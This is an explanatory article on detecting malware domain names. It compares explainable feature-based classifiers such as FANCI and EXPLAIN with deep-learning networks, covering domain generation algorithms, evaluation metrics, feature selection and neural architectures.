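# Explainable feature-based classifiers versus deep learning in malware-domain detection

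## What is a malware domain, and what does a classifier have to decide?

A malware domain is an internet domain name that attackers use to deliver malicious software or to send commands to machines it has already infected. Defenders look for these names in network traffic, but there is far too much traffic for people to read, so they first use a classifier, a program that sorts each name into a category such as benign or malicious. Feature-based classifiers decide from named quantities that a person designed, such as the length of a name or its share of vowels. Neural classifiers are deep-learning models that learn their own features from the raw characters. They score higher on most benchmarks, but it is harder to find out why they flagged a particular name.

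Most research that directly compares the two kinds of classifier is about domain names that an algorithm inside the malware generates. Its results are much less certain to apply to phishing sites and look-alike names, which attackers often pick to fool human readers.

### From a name to an address

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people use, such as marketing.example.com, into the numeric IP addresses computers use to find one another. The parts of a name separated by dots are called labels. Here "com" is the top-level domain, "example" is a label that an organisation registered, and "marketing" is a subdivision the organisation added itself. Anyone can apply for a name through a registrar, a company that checks that the name is free and enters it with the body that runs the top-level domain. The registered part of a name consists of the registered label and the suffix it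 sits under, such as com or co.uk. Researchers call this the e2LD, for effective second-level domain, though some use the term for the label alone.

*Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, describes a DNS lookup. A browser looking up example.com sends the name to a resolving name server, typically run by an employer or internet provider. If that server still has the answer from an earlier request, it returns that answer. Otherwise it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for com. Those refer it to the server for example.com, which returns the address. If the name does not exist, the response is an error code, NXDOMAIN, which *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) lists among the standard response codes. A name that gets this response is called a non-existent domain, or NXD.

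A connection cannot start until the lookup returns an address, so the resolving server is a good place to monitor lookups and block connections.

### Why attackers generate names

Malware is of limited use to its operator without a way to reach the infected machine. Infected machines under one operator form a botnet. They contact a command-and-control server (C2 server) for updates and instructions, such as which target to flood with traffic, and send stolen data there. If the malware contains a fixed address or name, anyone who captures a copy can extract it and put it on a blocklist, a list of names that a resolver refuses to translate. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes blocklists as static because their keepers update them only after an outside and often manual search for new names. Botmasters, the people who run botnets, responded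 to blocklists by making the names change.

They did it with a domain generation algorithm (DGA), code in the malware that produces many domain names, a few of which the attacker registers. Plohmann (2015), in *DGArchive*, gives a seven-line example from the Pushdo malware. It uses a simple number generator, X<sub>n+1</sub> = (a·X<sub>n</sub> + c) mod m, which multiplies the last number by one constant, adds another, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Ten numbers become ten letters, and an eleventh picks one of five endings, producing names such as xirgbebore.tv and bsbuhapqbw.org. The letters look random, but the starting values, called the seed, determine them entirely, so the botmaster can run the same code with the same seed and get the same list. Many families also use the date. According to *Dynamic Resolution* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of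 attack techniques, the Conficker worm seeds its algorithm with the current day, so its names change daily.

Not all generated names look like gibberish. A DGA family is the set of domains that one such algorithm produces, and *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) gives samples from six families. Kraken's names, such as cdzogoexis.tv, look like random letters. Matsnu joins English words, as in company-depend.com. VolatileCedar shuffles the letters of a single plausible name, turning getadobeflashplayer.net into egtadobeflashplayer.net. Of the 40 families Plohmann compared in 2015, 34 used arithmetic on characters and only three used word lists.

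DGAs favour the attacker, who needs to register only one of the generated names, while the defender has to block them all. Depending on the family, a DGA generates between 1 and 10,000 names a day. Plohmann checked the registration history of about 18.5 million generated names and found that 0.62% had ever been registered. Takedowns of three botnets accounted for 73% of those registrations. Of the 40 families, 28 had no other working route to their C2 server, so a defender who could block every generated name would cut them off.

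Once analysts have reverse-engineered a DGA and know its seed, they can compute its names in advance, just as the botmaster does. Leaving aside Conficker, which generates 125 million names, Plohmann found only one name (wttttf.net) that two different families produced. Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, concluded that such lists reliably identify the malware family and even the campaign. But obtaining and reverse-engineering the malware is slow and expensive, and MITRE ATT&CK notes that seeds can be unique to each copy. A classifier is therefore mainly useful for names that no list contains yet. When Schüppen and colleagues ran theirs on real networks, it found ten DGAs that were missing from the main archive, at least four of which they believed were completely unknown.

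### One infected machine

Suppose an office laptop is infected with malware of this kind. The malware reads the date, runs its generator and gets a list of 1,000 names. It looks up the first name, and the office's resolver works down from the root and returns NXDOMAIN. The next 410 lookups also fail. The 412th returns an address because the botmaster registered that name the night before. The laptop connects, and the botmaster can now send it commands.

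The resolver's log now holds 411 NXDs from one laptop. Drichel, Faerber and Meyer (2021) point out in *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification* that a defender who reads these entries in time may find the infection before the laptop reaches its controller. This is why so much of the research concentrates on failed lookups.

But failed lookups also happen in normal network use. Schüppen and colleagues sorted the harmless ones by cause. People mistype addresses (univresity.edu). Devices with out-of-date settings keep looking for servers that are gone. Some legitimate software uses the DNS for purposes it wasn't designed for. Antivirus programs check file signatures through it, and Google Chrome looks up random strings to test whether the network is tampering with answers. One Chrome lookup in their recordings was for kaqoeizerbo, and a human reader couldn't tell from the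 letters that it came from a browser and cdzogoexis from a botnet.

Names that people chose can also mislead a detector. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) report in *DRIFT* that their detector wrongly flagged jgpnis, the initials of the public transport service in the Serbian city of Niš, and hexieshaanxi, a romanised Chinese name. It also passed names like elanat-amys, which are pronounceable, look almost human-made, and come mostly from the Gazavat malware family.

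Infoblox's *Registered DGAs* describes a newer practice in which attackers use an algorithm to register large batches of names at once. Lookups of these names succeed, so detectors that watch only NXDs miss them.

### Two tasks, and two ways to divide the classifiers

A binary classifier decides whether a name is benign or malicious, while a multiclass classifier decides which DGA family produced it or that it is benign. A defender who knows the family can tell which malware is probably on the machine, and therefore what it may have stolen and how to remove it. An infection that harvests banking passwords calls for different steps from one that sends spam.

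The multiclass task is much harder because it involves telling many DGAs apart. Drichel and colleagues had 90 in 2021, and there are more now. Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer (2022) observe that a multiclass classifier can only assign names to families in its training data, whereas a binary classifier can flag names from a DGA nobody has seen before.

A name-only classifier uses just the domain name, while a context-aware one also uses traffic, registration or other records. Pleiades, a context-aware system built by Antonakakis and colleagues, groups similar NXDs from many machines on a network, then matches the set of NXDs from each machine against the groups. This requires extensive tracking of which machines looked up which domains. Name-only classifiers need fewer resources to run and intrude less on users, and *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) cites several earlier studies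 in which they performed as well as context-aware classifiers or better.

Feature-based and neural classifiers also differ in how they reach a decision. A feature-based classifier first turns the domain name into a set of numbers, called features, that a person defined. The FANCI system of Schüppen and colleagues uses 21 of them. The classifier then applies a fairly simple learning method to these numbers, such as a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. A neural classifier turns each character into a number and learns the rest in training. Feature-based classifiers have a reputation for being easier to explain, but Drichel and colleagues argue that they work much like black boxes too if the developers do not disclose how they chose the features.

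### Counting the errors

One invented example can define all half a dozen measures used in the published comparisons. A classifier receives 1,000 domain names, of which 900 are benign, 90 are from Kraken and 10 are from Matsnu. The rows of the table give the true source, and the columns give the classifier's verdict.

| True source | Verdict: benign | Verdict: Kraken | Verdict: Matsnu |
|---|---|---|---|
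| Benign (900) | 880 | 20 | 0 |
| Kraken (90) | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Matsnu (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the binary task, any family verdict counts as "malicious". The classifier flagged 110 names and was right about 90. Precision is the share of flagged names that are malicious, here 90/110, or 82%. Recall is the share of malicious names that the classifier flagged, here 90/100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.86 here. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 just by flagging everything.

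The false positive rate is the share of benign names flagged, 20/900, or 2.2%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious names missed, 10/100, or 10%. Precision is calculated over flagged names rather than benign ones, so it falls as malicious names get rarer, even if the false positive rate stays the same. In real traffic, malicious names are far rarer than the one in ten in this example.

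The same verdicts look much worse on the multiclass task. Kraken's F1 is 0.90, because the classifier found every Kraken name but wrongly added 20 benign ones. The benign class scores 0.98 and Matsnu scores zero. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean over the classes, so the ten Matsnu names count as much as the 900 benign ones, and the result is (0.90 + 0.98 + 0)/3, or 0.63. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 97%, even though the classifier misses one of its two malware families completely. Drichel and colleagues use macro-averaging for this reason, since some DGA families supply thousands of samples and others a handful.

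### Where the test names come from

The malicious names nearly always come from *DGArchive*, a database run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and open to applicants after a brief vetting. Its researchers reimplement each DGA and run it with the known seeds, so each name's label comes from the algorithm that generated it. In late 2015 the database covered 43 families and variants. Lee and colleagues found 151 families there and, from 148 of them, drew more than 149 million distinct names active between 2017 and 2025.

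Benign names are harder to collect than malicious ones, and researchers get them in two ways. Some record failed lookups on a real network. Drichel and colleagues used a month of failed lookups from the campus of RWTH Aachen University in Germany, which contained about 26 million distinct non-existent domains (NXDs). Others download a ranking of popular websites, such as Alexa (discontinued in 2022) or Tranco.

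Recorded traffic and popularity lists are both biased. Recorded traffic may include malware that nobody has noticed, and filtering it against DGArchive removes only the names already in the archive. Popularity lists contain registered names, whereas most generated names are unregistered. Drichel and Meyer warn that pairing the two may distort training, presumably because a model can then learn to recognize registered names instead of harmless ones. The lists also include some malicious names, and about a third of their entries change in a year.

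These choices affect every score in the literature. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024) checked 38 papers against nine common assumptions about experiments and deployment, and judged that most of the approaches rest on a fragile basis.

### The person who reads the verdict

In a sizeable company or agency, a flagged name goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives security alerts and decides which to act on. An alert is an automatic notice that something in the logs looks wrong. Here it might contain a domain name, a time, the address of the machine that looked up the domain and the classifier's verdict.

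Before closing the alert, the analyst has to determine whether the machine is infected. The first step is to find the machine. Office networks assign addresses temporarily, so Rose and colleagues advise keeping a history of which device held which address. The analyst then looks at the pattern of lookups. One strange name is probably a typo, but several hundred from the same laptop in ten minutes probably are not. FANCI groups its flagged names by device and time for this purpose. Next, the analyst looks for a harmless explanation, for instance by checking whether a browser sent the lookups. If there is none, the analyst tries to identify the malware family.

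An analyst who trusts a false alarm takes a working machine away from a colleague, and one who dismisses a true alarm leaves an intruder on the network. A score of 0.98 beside the domain name does little to help the analyst avoid either mistake. A verdict that comes with reasons might be more useful. If the reasons are that the name has almost no vowels and a length typical of one malware family, the analyst can compare them with the other evidence on the screen. Drichel and colleagues named SOC analysts among the main intended users of their feature-based classifier for this reason. But neural classifiers score better on benchmarks, which raises the question of how much accuracy, if any, a security team gives up for a verdict it can inspect.

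## How does a feature-based classifier reach a verdict?

A person can check by hand the measurements that a feature-based classifier takes of a domain name, but it is much harder to follow how a random forest then uses them. Two classifiers from RWTH Aachen University illustrate both steps. FANCI (2018) is binary, while EXPLAIN (2021) also names the domain generation algorithm (DGA) family.

### What FANCI measures

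Schüppen and colleagues designed FANCI's 21 features to use only the domain name itself. Twelve are structural, such as the length of the name and whether it contains an IP address. Seven are linguistic, such as the share of vowels or digits. The last two are statistical. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly occurrences are spread across the different characters in a name. The second is based on n-grams, sequences of n neighbouring characters. FANCI counts how often each single character, pair and triple occurs in the name, and summarises each of these three sets of counts with seven numbers (mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median and the two quartiles). The n-gram feature therefore yields 21 numbers, and all the features together yield 41.

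Some features help to recognise harmless names. One equals 1 only when the name is a single repeated string, as in rwth-aachen.derwth-aachen.de, a pattern that usually comes from badly configured software.

Many of the features exclude the dots and the public suffix, such as com or co.uk. Schüppen and colleagues reasoned that the suffix does not help to tell attackers from honest registrants, because both choose from the same official suffixes.

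A single feature can easily mislead. For example, bnxd.rwth-aachen.de is a harmless name from the university's network. Removing the dots and suffix leaves bnxdrwth-aachen, which has 15 characters. Ten of them are in runs of two or more consonants (bnxdrwth and ch), a ratio of 0.67. The malicious name dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net has a ratio of only 0.36 and a larger share of vowels, 0.30 against 0.21. Both features make the harmless name look more suspicious, because German universities often use acronyms. Other features correctly make the malicious name look more suspicious, since a fifth of its characters are digits and it is much longer. The classifier has to learn how to weigh such conflicting evidence.

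### EXPLAIN's candidates, and two names worked through

FANCI's features are much less useful for telling DGA families apart. When Drichel and colleagues retrained FANCI on 91 classes (90 DGA families plus benign names), its best macro-averaged F1 was 0.57. For EXPLAIN they therefore gathered 136 candidate features (64 linguistic, 17 structural and 55 statistical), some from earlier work and some of their own. Each feature is still extracted from a single domain name.

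Most candidate features target a particular difference between families. Thirty-seven of them count single characters. One encodes the first two characters as a number, because some families' names always begin the same way (Xxhex names start with "xx"). Several describe the suffix, which FANCI mostly skipped. Suffixes can help separate families because different families use different sets of them, even if malware as a whole uses the same ones as everyone else. Fourteen are randomness tests of the kind cryptographers use to check number generators. Drichel and colleagues hoped these would distinguish the number generators inside different DGAs.

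They also published the feature values for two non-existent domains: iee-security.org, a typo for ieee-security.org, and mwkwhvkdpp.info, a name from the Conficker worm. The values below are for the registered label without the suffix.

| Feature | iee-security | mwkwhvkdpp | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel ratio | 0.50 | 0 | Correctly |
| Longest run of consonants | 2 | 10 | Correctly |
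| Share of characters in consonant runs | 0.17 | 1.00 | Correctly |
| Longest run of vowels | 3 | 0 | Correctly |
| Entropy | 3.02 | 2.72 | The wrong way |
| Length | 12 | 10 | Hardly at all |
| Letter sum | 238 | 237 | Nowhere |

The first four are easy to verify. Six of the 12 characters in iee-security are vowels (counting the hyphen as a character and y as a consonant), and its longest run of consonants is the "ty" at the end. The Conficker name has no vowels, so all ten of its letters form a single run of consonants.

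Entropy is more surprising, because people tend to expect random names to have more of it. The formula is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the name. In iee-security, e occurs three times, i twice and seven other characters once each, which gives 3.02 bits. In mwkwhvkdpp, three letters occur twice and four occur once, which gives 2.72. But a string's entropy cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of its length, which is 3.58 for 12 characters and 3.32 for ten, so the longer name can reach a higher value. Dividing each entropy by its maximum gives almost equal values of 0.84 and 0.82.

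The entropy of letter pairs has the same problem to a greater degree, because it depends only on a name's length when no pair repeats. Neither name repeats a pair, so the values are log₂ 11 and log₂ 9, the logarithms of the number of pairs.

The letter sum adds up the letters in a domain name, with each letter given a number from a = 10 to z = 35. Two names that look nothing alike can have sums that differ by 1.

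The Kraken name cdzogoexis has a vowel ratio of 0.40, and its longest run of consonants is three. The figures are 0.29 and two for Matsnu's company-depend, and 0.55 and two for the harmless Chrome lookup kaqoeizerbo. The longest run of consonants cannot separate company-depend from kaqoeizerbo, since it is two in both. A cut-off of 0.45 on the vowel ratio would sort these three names correctly, but it would wrongly flag the harmless bnxd.rwth-aachen.de, whose ratio is 0.21, so the classifier has to combine features.

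### How trees vote

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. The classifier starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer for a domain name until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds the verdict.

The training program builds the tree by looking for questions that separate the classes. A common measure of how well a question does this is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of each class in a group of names. It is the chance that two names drawn at random from the group, putting the first one back, belong to different classes. Suppose a group holds five benign names and five from Conficker, which gives it an impurity of 0.5. The question "is the longest run of consonants above four?" might put four Conficker names on one side and the remaining Conficker name with the five benign ones on the other. The first side has an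 impurity of 0 and the second 0.28, for an average of 0.17 weighted by size. A question about entropy that leaves three of one class and two of the other on each side only lowers the impurity to 0.48. So the program picks the question about consonants, then repeats the process within each side.

A single tree grown like this tends to fit accidents of its training data. A random forest reduces the problem by growing many trees that differ from one another. Each tree usually gets its own random sample of the training names, and at each split it may choose only from a random subset of the features. As scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* explains, the errors of such trees are partly independent, so some of them cancel out when the forest averages its trees. (Scikit-learn is the free Python library that EXPLAIN uses.)

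In a textbook random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. Scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead, which can change the verdict. If three trees put the probability that a name is malicious at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a majority vote labels it benign by two to one, but the average is 0.57, so scikit-learn labels it malicious. The two methods agree whenever each leaf contains names of only one class.

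FANCI's final forest has 785 trees, and each split chooses among 18 randomly drawn features.

### Four ways to choose features

Drichel and colleagues set out to reduce their 136 candidate features to save computing time and improve the scores. They divided their data into two sets of about 500,000 names, one for choosing features and one reserved for the final comparison. They immediately dropped three features that carried no information about the class, then used four methods to choose among the other 133.

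Two of these are filter methods, which score features from the data without training a classifier. ReliefF takes each training name in turn as the target. It finds the k most similar names in the same class, called hits, and the k most similar names in other classes, called misses. Ten is the usual choice for k. A useful feature should have similar values for the target and its hits, and different values for the target and its misses. For each hit and miss, the method therefore adjusts the feature's score W:

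W ← W − diff(target, hit)/(n·k) + diff(target, miss)/(n·k)

Here n is the number of training names, and diff is the gap between two values divided by the feature's range. Suppose the target is mwkwhvkdpp, with a vowel ratio of 0, and that one hit has a ratio of 0.1 and one miss has 0.5. If the ratios in the data run from 0 to 1, this comparison adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the score before the division by n·k. Final scores lie between −1 and 1.

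*Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (Urbanowicz, Olson and colleagues, 2017) introduced MultiSURF, which removes the need to choose k, the number of neighbours. It calculates the distance from the target to every other name and counts a name as a neighbour only if its distance is less than the mean minus half a standard deviation. A target in a crowded region can therefore have many more neighbours than an isolated one.

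Drichel and colleagues describe methods of this kind as "not sensitive to feature interactions", but Urbanowicz and colleagues present the ability to detect interactions as their main strength. If a family's names are either long with digits or short without them, and benign names are either long without digits or short with them, neither length nor the presence of digits separates the classes alone. But the nearest hits agree with the target on both features, while the nearest misses differ on one of them, so both features gain points. *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection* (Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Relief-based methods fail on interactions of four or five features that have no effect individually, and that newer variants, which give closer neighbours more weight, beat MultiSURF overall. Both this study and that of Urbanowicz and colleagues used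 simulated data, most of it genetic, so the ranking may not carry over to domain names.

Neither ReliefF nor MultiSURF removes duplicates, so two features that measure nearly the same thing both get a high score. Drichel and colleagues kept every feature that scored above the average, which left 41 with ReliefF and 59 with MultiSURF.

The other two methods are versions of recursive feature elimination, which trains a classifier on all the features, drops the least important one, then retrains and repeats. It tests each set of features on names held back from training and keeps the set that scores best. This is slower than filtering, but it selects features by how well they work together in the classifier. Drichel and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which feature is least important.

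Mean decrease in impurity adds up how much the questions about a feature lowered the Gini impurity across all the trees. It needs no extra computation, because the training program has already calculated it. But it reflects only the training data, and scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that it strongly favours features with many distinct values. These features offer more places to cut, so one of the cuts is more likely to work by luck.

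Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the domain names and measures how far the classifier's score falls. If F1 is normally 0.75 and averages 0.71 over several shuffles, the feature's importance is 0.04. The test can use held-back names, which avoids the bias towards features with many values. However, when two features are near-duplicates, both look unimportant, because the classifier can still use one when the other is shuffled. Eliminating features one at a time partly fixes this, because removing one of the pair raises the importance of the other.

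Elimination by impurity kept 52 features, about ten of them statistical, while elimination by permutation kept 28, of which only the entropy of letter pairs was statistical. This difference fits the known bias of the impurity measure toward features with many distinct values, which include many of the statistical features.

### Why 28 features can beat 136

Drichel and colleagues also combined the four selections, trying both the 11 features that all four methods had chosen and the 76 that at least one had chosen. They then reduced the 76 to 64 by grouping features whose values rise and fall together and keeping one from each group.

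| Feature set | Features | F1 on the selection data | F1 on fresh names, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 136 | 0.728 | – |
| ReliefF | 41 | 0.717 | – |
| MultiSURF | 59 | 0.729 | – |
| Elimination by impurity | 52 | 0.743 | – |
| Elimination by permutation | 28 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| Chosen by all four methods | 11 | 0.645 | – |
| Chosen by any method | 76 | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| The 76 without near-duplicates | 64 | 0.747 | 0.780 |

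On the selection data, the 28-feature set beat the full list of 136 by almost three points. Removing features can help because a forest does not consider every feature at every split. By default, scikit-learn draws a random subset about as large as the square root of the number of features, which is 11 out of 136 or five out of 28. If ten features are useful for some split and all ten survive the selection, a draw from 136 features misses all of them about 42% of the time, and the tree has to make a poor split. With 28 features, that happens about 9% of the time. Poor splits also give a tree more opportunities to fit noise in its training data.

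The order reversed in the last column, where the 76-feature set scored 1.7 points higher than the 28-feature set on new names. Drichel and colleagues had also tuned the forests in the meantime. Elimination by permutation had picked its 28 features because they scored well on the selection data, so some of its lead there was probably overfitting. Drichel and colleagues had worried about this and carried three sets forward instead of only the winner. The safest reading is that most of the 136 candidate features are unnecessary, but 28 is slightly too few for the best score.

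Selection can also discard a feature that is useful for only a few families. Two years later, Drichel and Meyer used explanations of a neural classifier to find features that EXPLAIN lacked, including a count of hyphens. This count had been among the 136 candidates, but it matters for only a few families, so none of the four selection methods had kept it. Adding it back raised the F1 for the Redyms family by 53 points.

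Drichel and Meyer also added all 14 randomness tests, now using each test's exact probability instead of a pass or fail. Together with the hyphen count, this raised the overall F1 by 0.8 points, from 0.767 to 0.775. Their study had 107 classes, so a gain of 53 points in one class adds about half a point to the average. Counting hyphens, which anyone can do by eye, therefore seems to account for about 0.5 points of the improvement, and the tests for only about 0.3.

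### Tuning, and one forest for each family

A forest has settings that training does not learn, such as the number of trees, their maximum depth and the number of features each split may consider. Trying every combination takes too long, so Drichel and colleagues used random search. Random search commonly uses 60 trials, which give a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of combinations. They ran 120, which gives about the same chance of landing in the best 2.5%.

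They ran the search for each of two ways of handling many families. A single random forest can handle all the families by itself. Hug (2021), in *random forests and multi-class probability*, a message to the scikit-learn mailing list, explains that each leaf stores a value for every class and that the program scores each split by its average benefit across all classes. A one-versus-rest classifier trains a separate forest for each class. One forest separates Conficker from everything else, another does the same for Kraken, and so on. The classifier picks the class whose forest gives the highest score.

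One-versus-rest did better than a single forest for all three feature sets on the selection data. On fresh names with the same 28 features, it scored 0.769 against the single forest's 0.761. A plausible reason is that a question that helps with only one small family has little effect on an average over 91 classes, but can matter a lot in that family's own forest. One-versus-rest does require 91 forests instead of one. Drichel and colleagues rejected a third arrangement, with a classifier for each of the 4,095 pairs of classes, because it was too slow.

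### Can a person follow the result?

EXPLAIN's best version uses 76 features in the one-versus-rest arrangement. Drichel and Meyer later said that some of its statistical features are hard for people to analyse. They described the classifier as a majority vote of 360 trees up to 43 levels deep, so a single tree can apply as many as 43 tests before it votes. They do not say whether 360 is the total or the number in each class's forest. If it is the number in each forest, which is how scikit-learn would normally apply the setting, a model for 107 classes contains 38,520 trees, too many for anyone to read. An attribution method can estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular verdict, but it does not show the steps each tree took to reach its vote.

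The features are still open to inspection, but some of them mean little to a human. The binary matrix rank test, for example, checks whether a grid of bits has the structure that chance would produce. EXPLAIN runs it on two encodings of the name. On one encoding, the test returns 1 for iee-security.org and 0 for the Conficker name, and on the other the results are reversed. Another randomness test, on the longest run of ones in the bits, returns 1 for both names. An analyst who learns that such a test contributed to an alert has nothing to compare the result with.

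*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model is only as interpretable as its features. In one of the projects it describes, social workers used a simple linear regression to help screen reports of child abuse. People had written its more than 400 features in plain language, but the features still caused most of the users' confusion. In another project, a DGA detector for security analysts used totals for each machine, such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the names. The analysts found the raw DNS logs more useful than these totals because they had to look at the names anyway to decide whether a machine was infected.

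Name-only classifiers make it easier for analysts to check the reasons for a verdict, because the raw data is the domain name, which is already on their screen. An analyst can check a reason like "ten consonants in a row" at a glance, but not one like "letter sum 237".

The best argument for the 28-feature version is that it could make predictions easier to interpret, as Drichel and colleagues suggested. Its features mostly support this. It contains none of the randomness tests. About a third of its features count single letters, and most of the others measure lengths, runs of consonants or vowels, or the share of digits.

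It isn't fully readable, though. It still uses the letter sum, and it also measures the longest run of letters whose numbers are prime (in the Conficker name, "hv", 17 and 31). Three of its length features differ only when a name has more than one label before the suffix. All three equal 12 for the first example name and 10 for the second, so an explanation that lists them separately would present one reason as three.

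The 28-feature version scores 1.7 points lower on F1 than the 76-feature one, and using a single forest instead of 91 lowers F1 by another 0.8 points. I think that loss is acceptable for a security team that intends to read the reasons for the verdicts, though it is uneven.

The average doesn't show that some families, such as Redyms, can go from well detected to almost undetected when one feature is missing. But a developer who notices such a gap can close it by adding one readable feature, as happened with the hyphen count.

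There is also some evidence that the forests could be smaller. Schüppen and colleagues tuned FANCI on six separate samples of 20,000 names each. The best forest had 17 trees on one sample (99.81% accuracy) and 785 on another (99.83%). They chose the largest number for the final version, which is sensible for accuracy because extra trees rarely do harm, but someone who wanted to read the trees would start from 17. This evidence covers only the binary task, which is much easier than naming the family.

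A single simple rule can describe some families. Every name from the Qadars family has exactly 12 letters or digits followed by com, net, org or top, which an analyst can check immediately. Matching this rule doesn't prove that a name comes from Qadars, since other names can fit the same pattern. Drichel and Meyer found that most of the families EXPLAIN still confuses generate similar names, which often fit the same patterns. Two families in the database, Ud4 and Dmsniff, even contained identical names. The maintainers of DGArchive confirmed that they were the same DGA, so no choice of features or forest size could have told them apart.

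## How does a neural network reach a verdict?

A neural classifier computes its verdict through several layers of multiplication and addition, using numbers called weights that the program sets during training. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but most of the weights are hard to interpret.

### One name through a network

Before B-ResNet, a binary classifier from *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, 2020), processes the earlier Conficker example, mwkwhvkdpp.info, a program converts the name to lowercase and replaces each character with an integer. Any numbering works as long as it never changes. If a to z are 1 to 26, the name begins 13, 23, 11, 23, 8. Networks process names in batches, and all names in a batch must have the same length, so the program adds zeros on the left until every name has 253 positions, the maximum length of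 a domain name. This 15-character name gets 238 zeros.

The integers are only labels, and their order carries no useful information. The first layer, the embedding, therefore replaces each integer with a list of 128 numbers from a lookup table. Both w's get the same list. The table starts out random, and training adjusts it along with all the other weights, so that characters with similar effects on the verdict get similar lists. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016) plotted the table from their network in *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Digits formed one cluster and letters another, so changing a 9 to a 5 should affect the score much less than changing it to a w.

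The name, now a grid of 253 positions by 128 numbers, goes to a convolutional layer. This layer consists of filters, blocks of weights that each cover a few neighbouring characters (four in B-ResNet). A filter multiplies the 512 numbers it covers by its own 512 weights and adds up the products. Then it moves along one character and repeats the calculation, covering mwkw, wkwh, kwhv and so on. A filter whose weights favoured consonants would produce a large number at each of these positions and a smaller one at "adob" in getadobeflashplayer.

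B-ResNet has 128 filters in this layer, so each position gets 128 new numbers. The program replaces the negative ones with zero and passes the results to a second convolutional layer. Each filter there covers four neighbouring outputs of the first layer, which together span seven characters of the name. A pooling step then keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values.

The last layer combines what remains into one weighted sum, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 4 gives 0.98.

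A multiclass network computes one sum, z, for each class. The softmax function turns these sums into scores by dividing each class's e<sup>z</sup> by the total of e<sup>z</sup> over all classes. If the sums are 1 for benign, 4 for Conficker and 2 for Kraken, the scores are 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11, and the verdict is Conficker.

Training starts with random weights and a set of labelled domain names. The program measures each error with a loss, −log p, where p is the score the network gave the correct answer. A malicious name that scores 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, while one that scores 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. The program works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the loss, then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over many batches until the network stops improving on a set of held-back names.

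### Three older designs that still supply the baselines

Woodbridge and colleagues described their 2016 network as the first deep-learning classifier for generated domains. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a name one character at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. At each character, a cell updates its value c:

c<sub>new</sub> = f · c<sub>old</sub> + i · g

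Here g is a value the cell computes from the current character and the previous outputs. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes for each character. The cell keeps its old value when f = 1 and i = 0, and replaces it with g when f = 0 and i = 1.

Suppose that in a hypothetical cell, f is 1 and the cell adds 1 at every consonant, while both gates are 0 at every vowel. Its value would climb to 10 on mwkwhvkdpp but never go above 2 on kaqoeizerbo, a harmless Chrome lookup. Such a cell would measure runs of consonants, as FANCI does, without anyone having specified that feature. The network of Woodbridge and colleagues has 128 cells, and their outputs after the last character go to the final layer.

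The memory cell also solves a training problem. In a simpler recurrent network, the training correction passes back through every character and can shrink at each step. If it halves each time, only about 0.003% is left after 15 characters. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 passes the correction back almost intact.

In 2018, Yu and colleagues proposed a convolutional network with two layers of 128 filters. According to Drichel and colleagues (2021), they reduced it from a text classifier with six convolutional layers, which tended to overfit domain names because the names are short and have no grammar. A convolutional network can process all positions at once, whereas an LSTM must process the characters in order. But two layers of narrow filters respond only to short stretches of the name.

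Adding convolutional layers lets the network examine a longer stretch of the domain name at once, but the correction used in training again shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Residual networks address this with skip connections. Each block is a pair of convolutional layers, and the program adds the block's input, x, to the layers' output, F(x), so part of the correction can bypass the layers unchanged. B-ResNet has one block. M-ResNet, its multiclass counterpart, has eleven, with 256 filters in each layer. In 2020, Drichel and colleagues got their best results with 11 to 14 blocks and chose 11 because it trained faster.

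These designs are old by machine learning standards, but researchers still compare new ones with them. In 2026, Lee and colleagues used two of the networks from Yu and colleagues' 2018 work, along with a newer network, as baselines for DRIFT.

### Making rare families count

A network trained on 8,000 names from one family and 142 from another can keep its total loss low even if it misclassifies the second. Woodbridge and colleagues tried to address this by merging their 30 families into 11 "super families". Scores improved, but defenders can no longer tell from a merged label which malware to remove.

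Tran and colleagues later proposed multiplying the loss for each name by a weight that depends on its class:

C<sub>i</sub> = (total samples / samples in class i)<sup>γ</sup>

With γ = 0, every name counts equally, while with γ = 1 every class does, however few names it has. Tran and colleagues chose 0.3 by experiment, and the 2020 study of B-ResNet and M-ResNet used the same value.

That study's multiclass training set had about 421,000 domain names, including 8,000 from Ramnit and 142 from Hesperbot.

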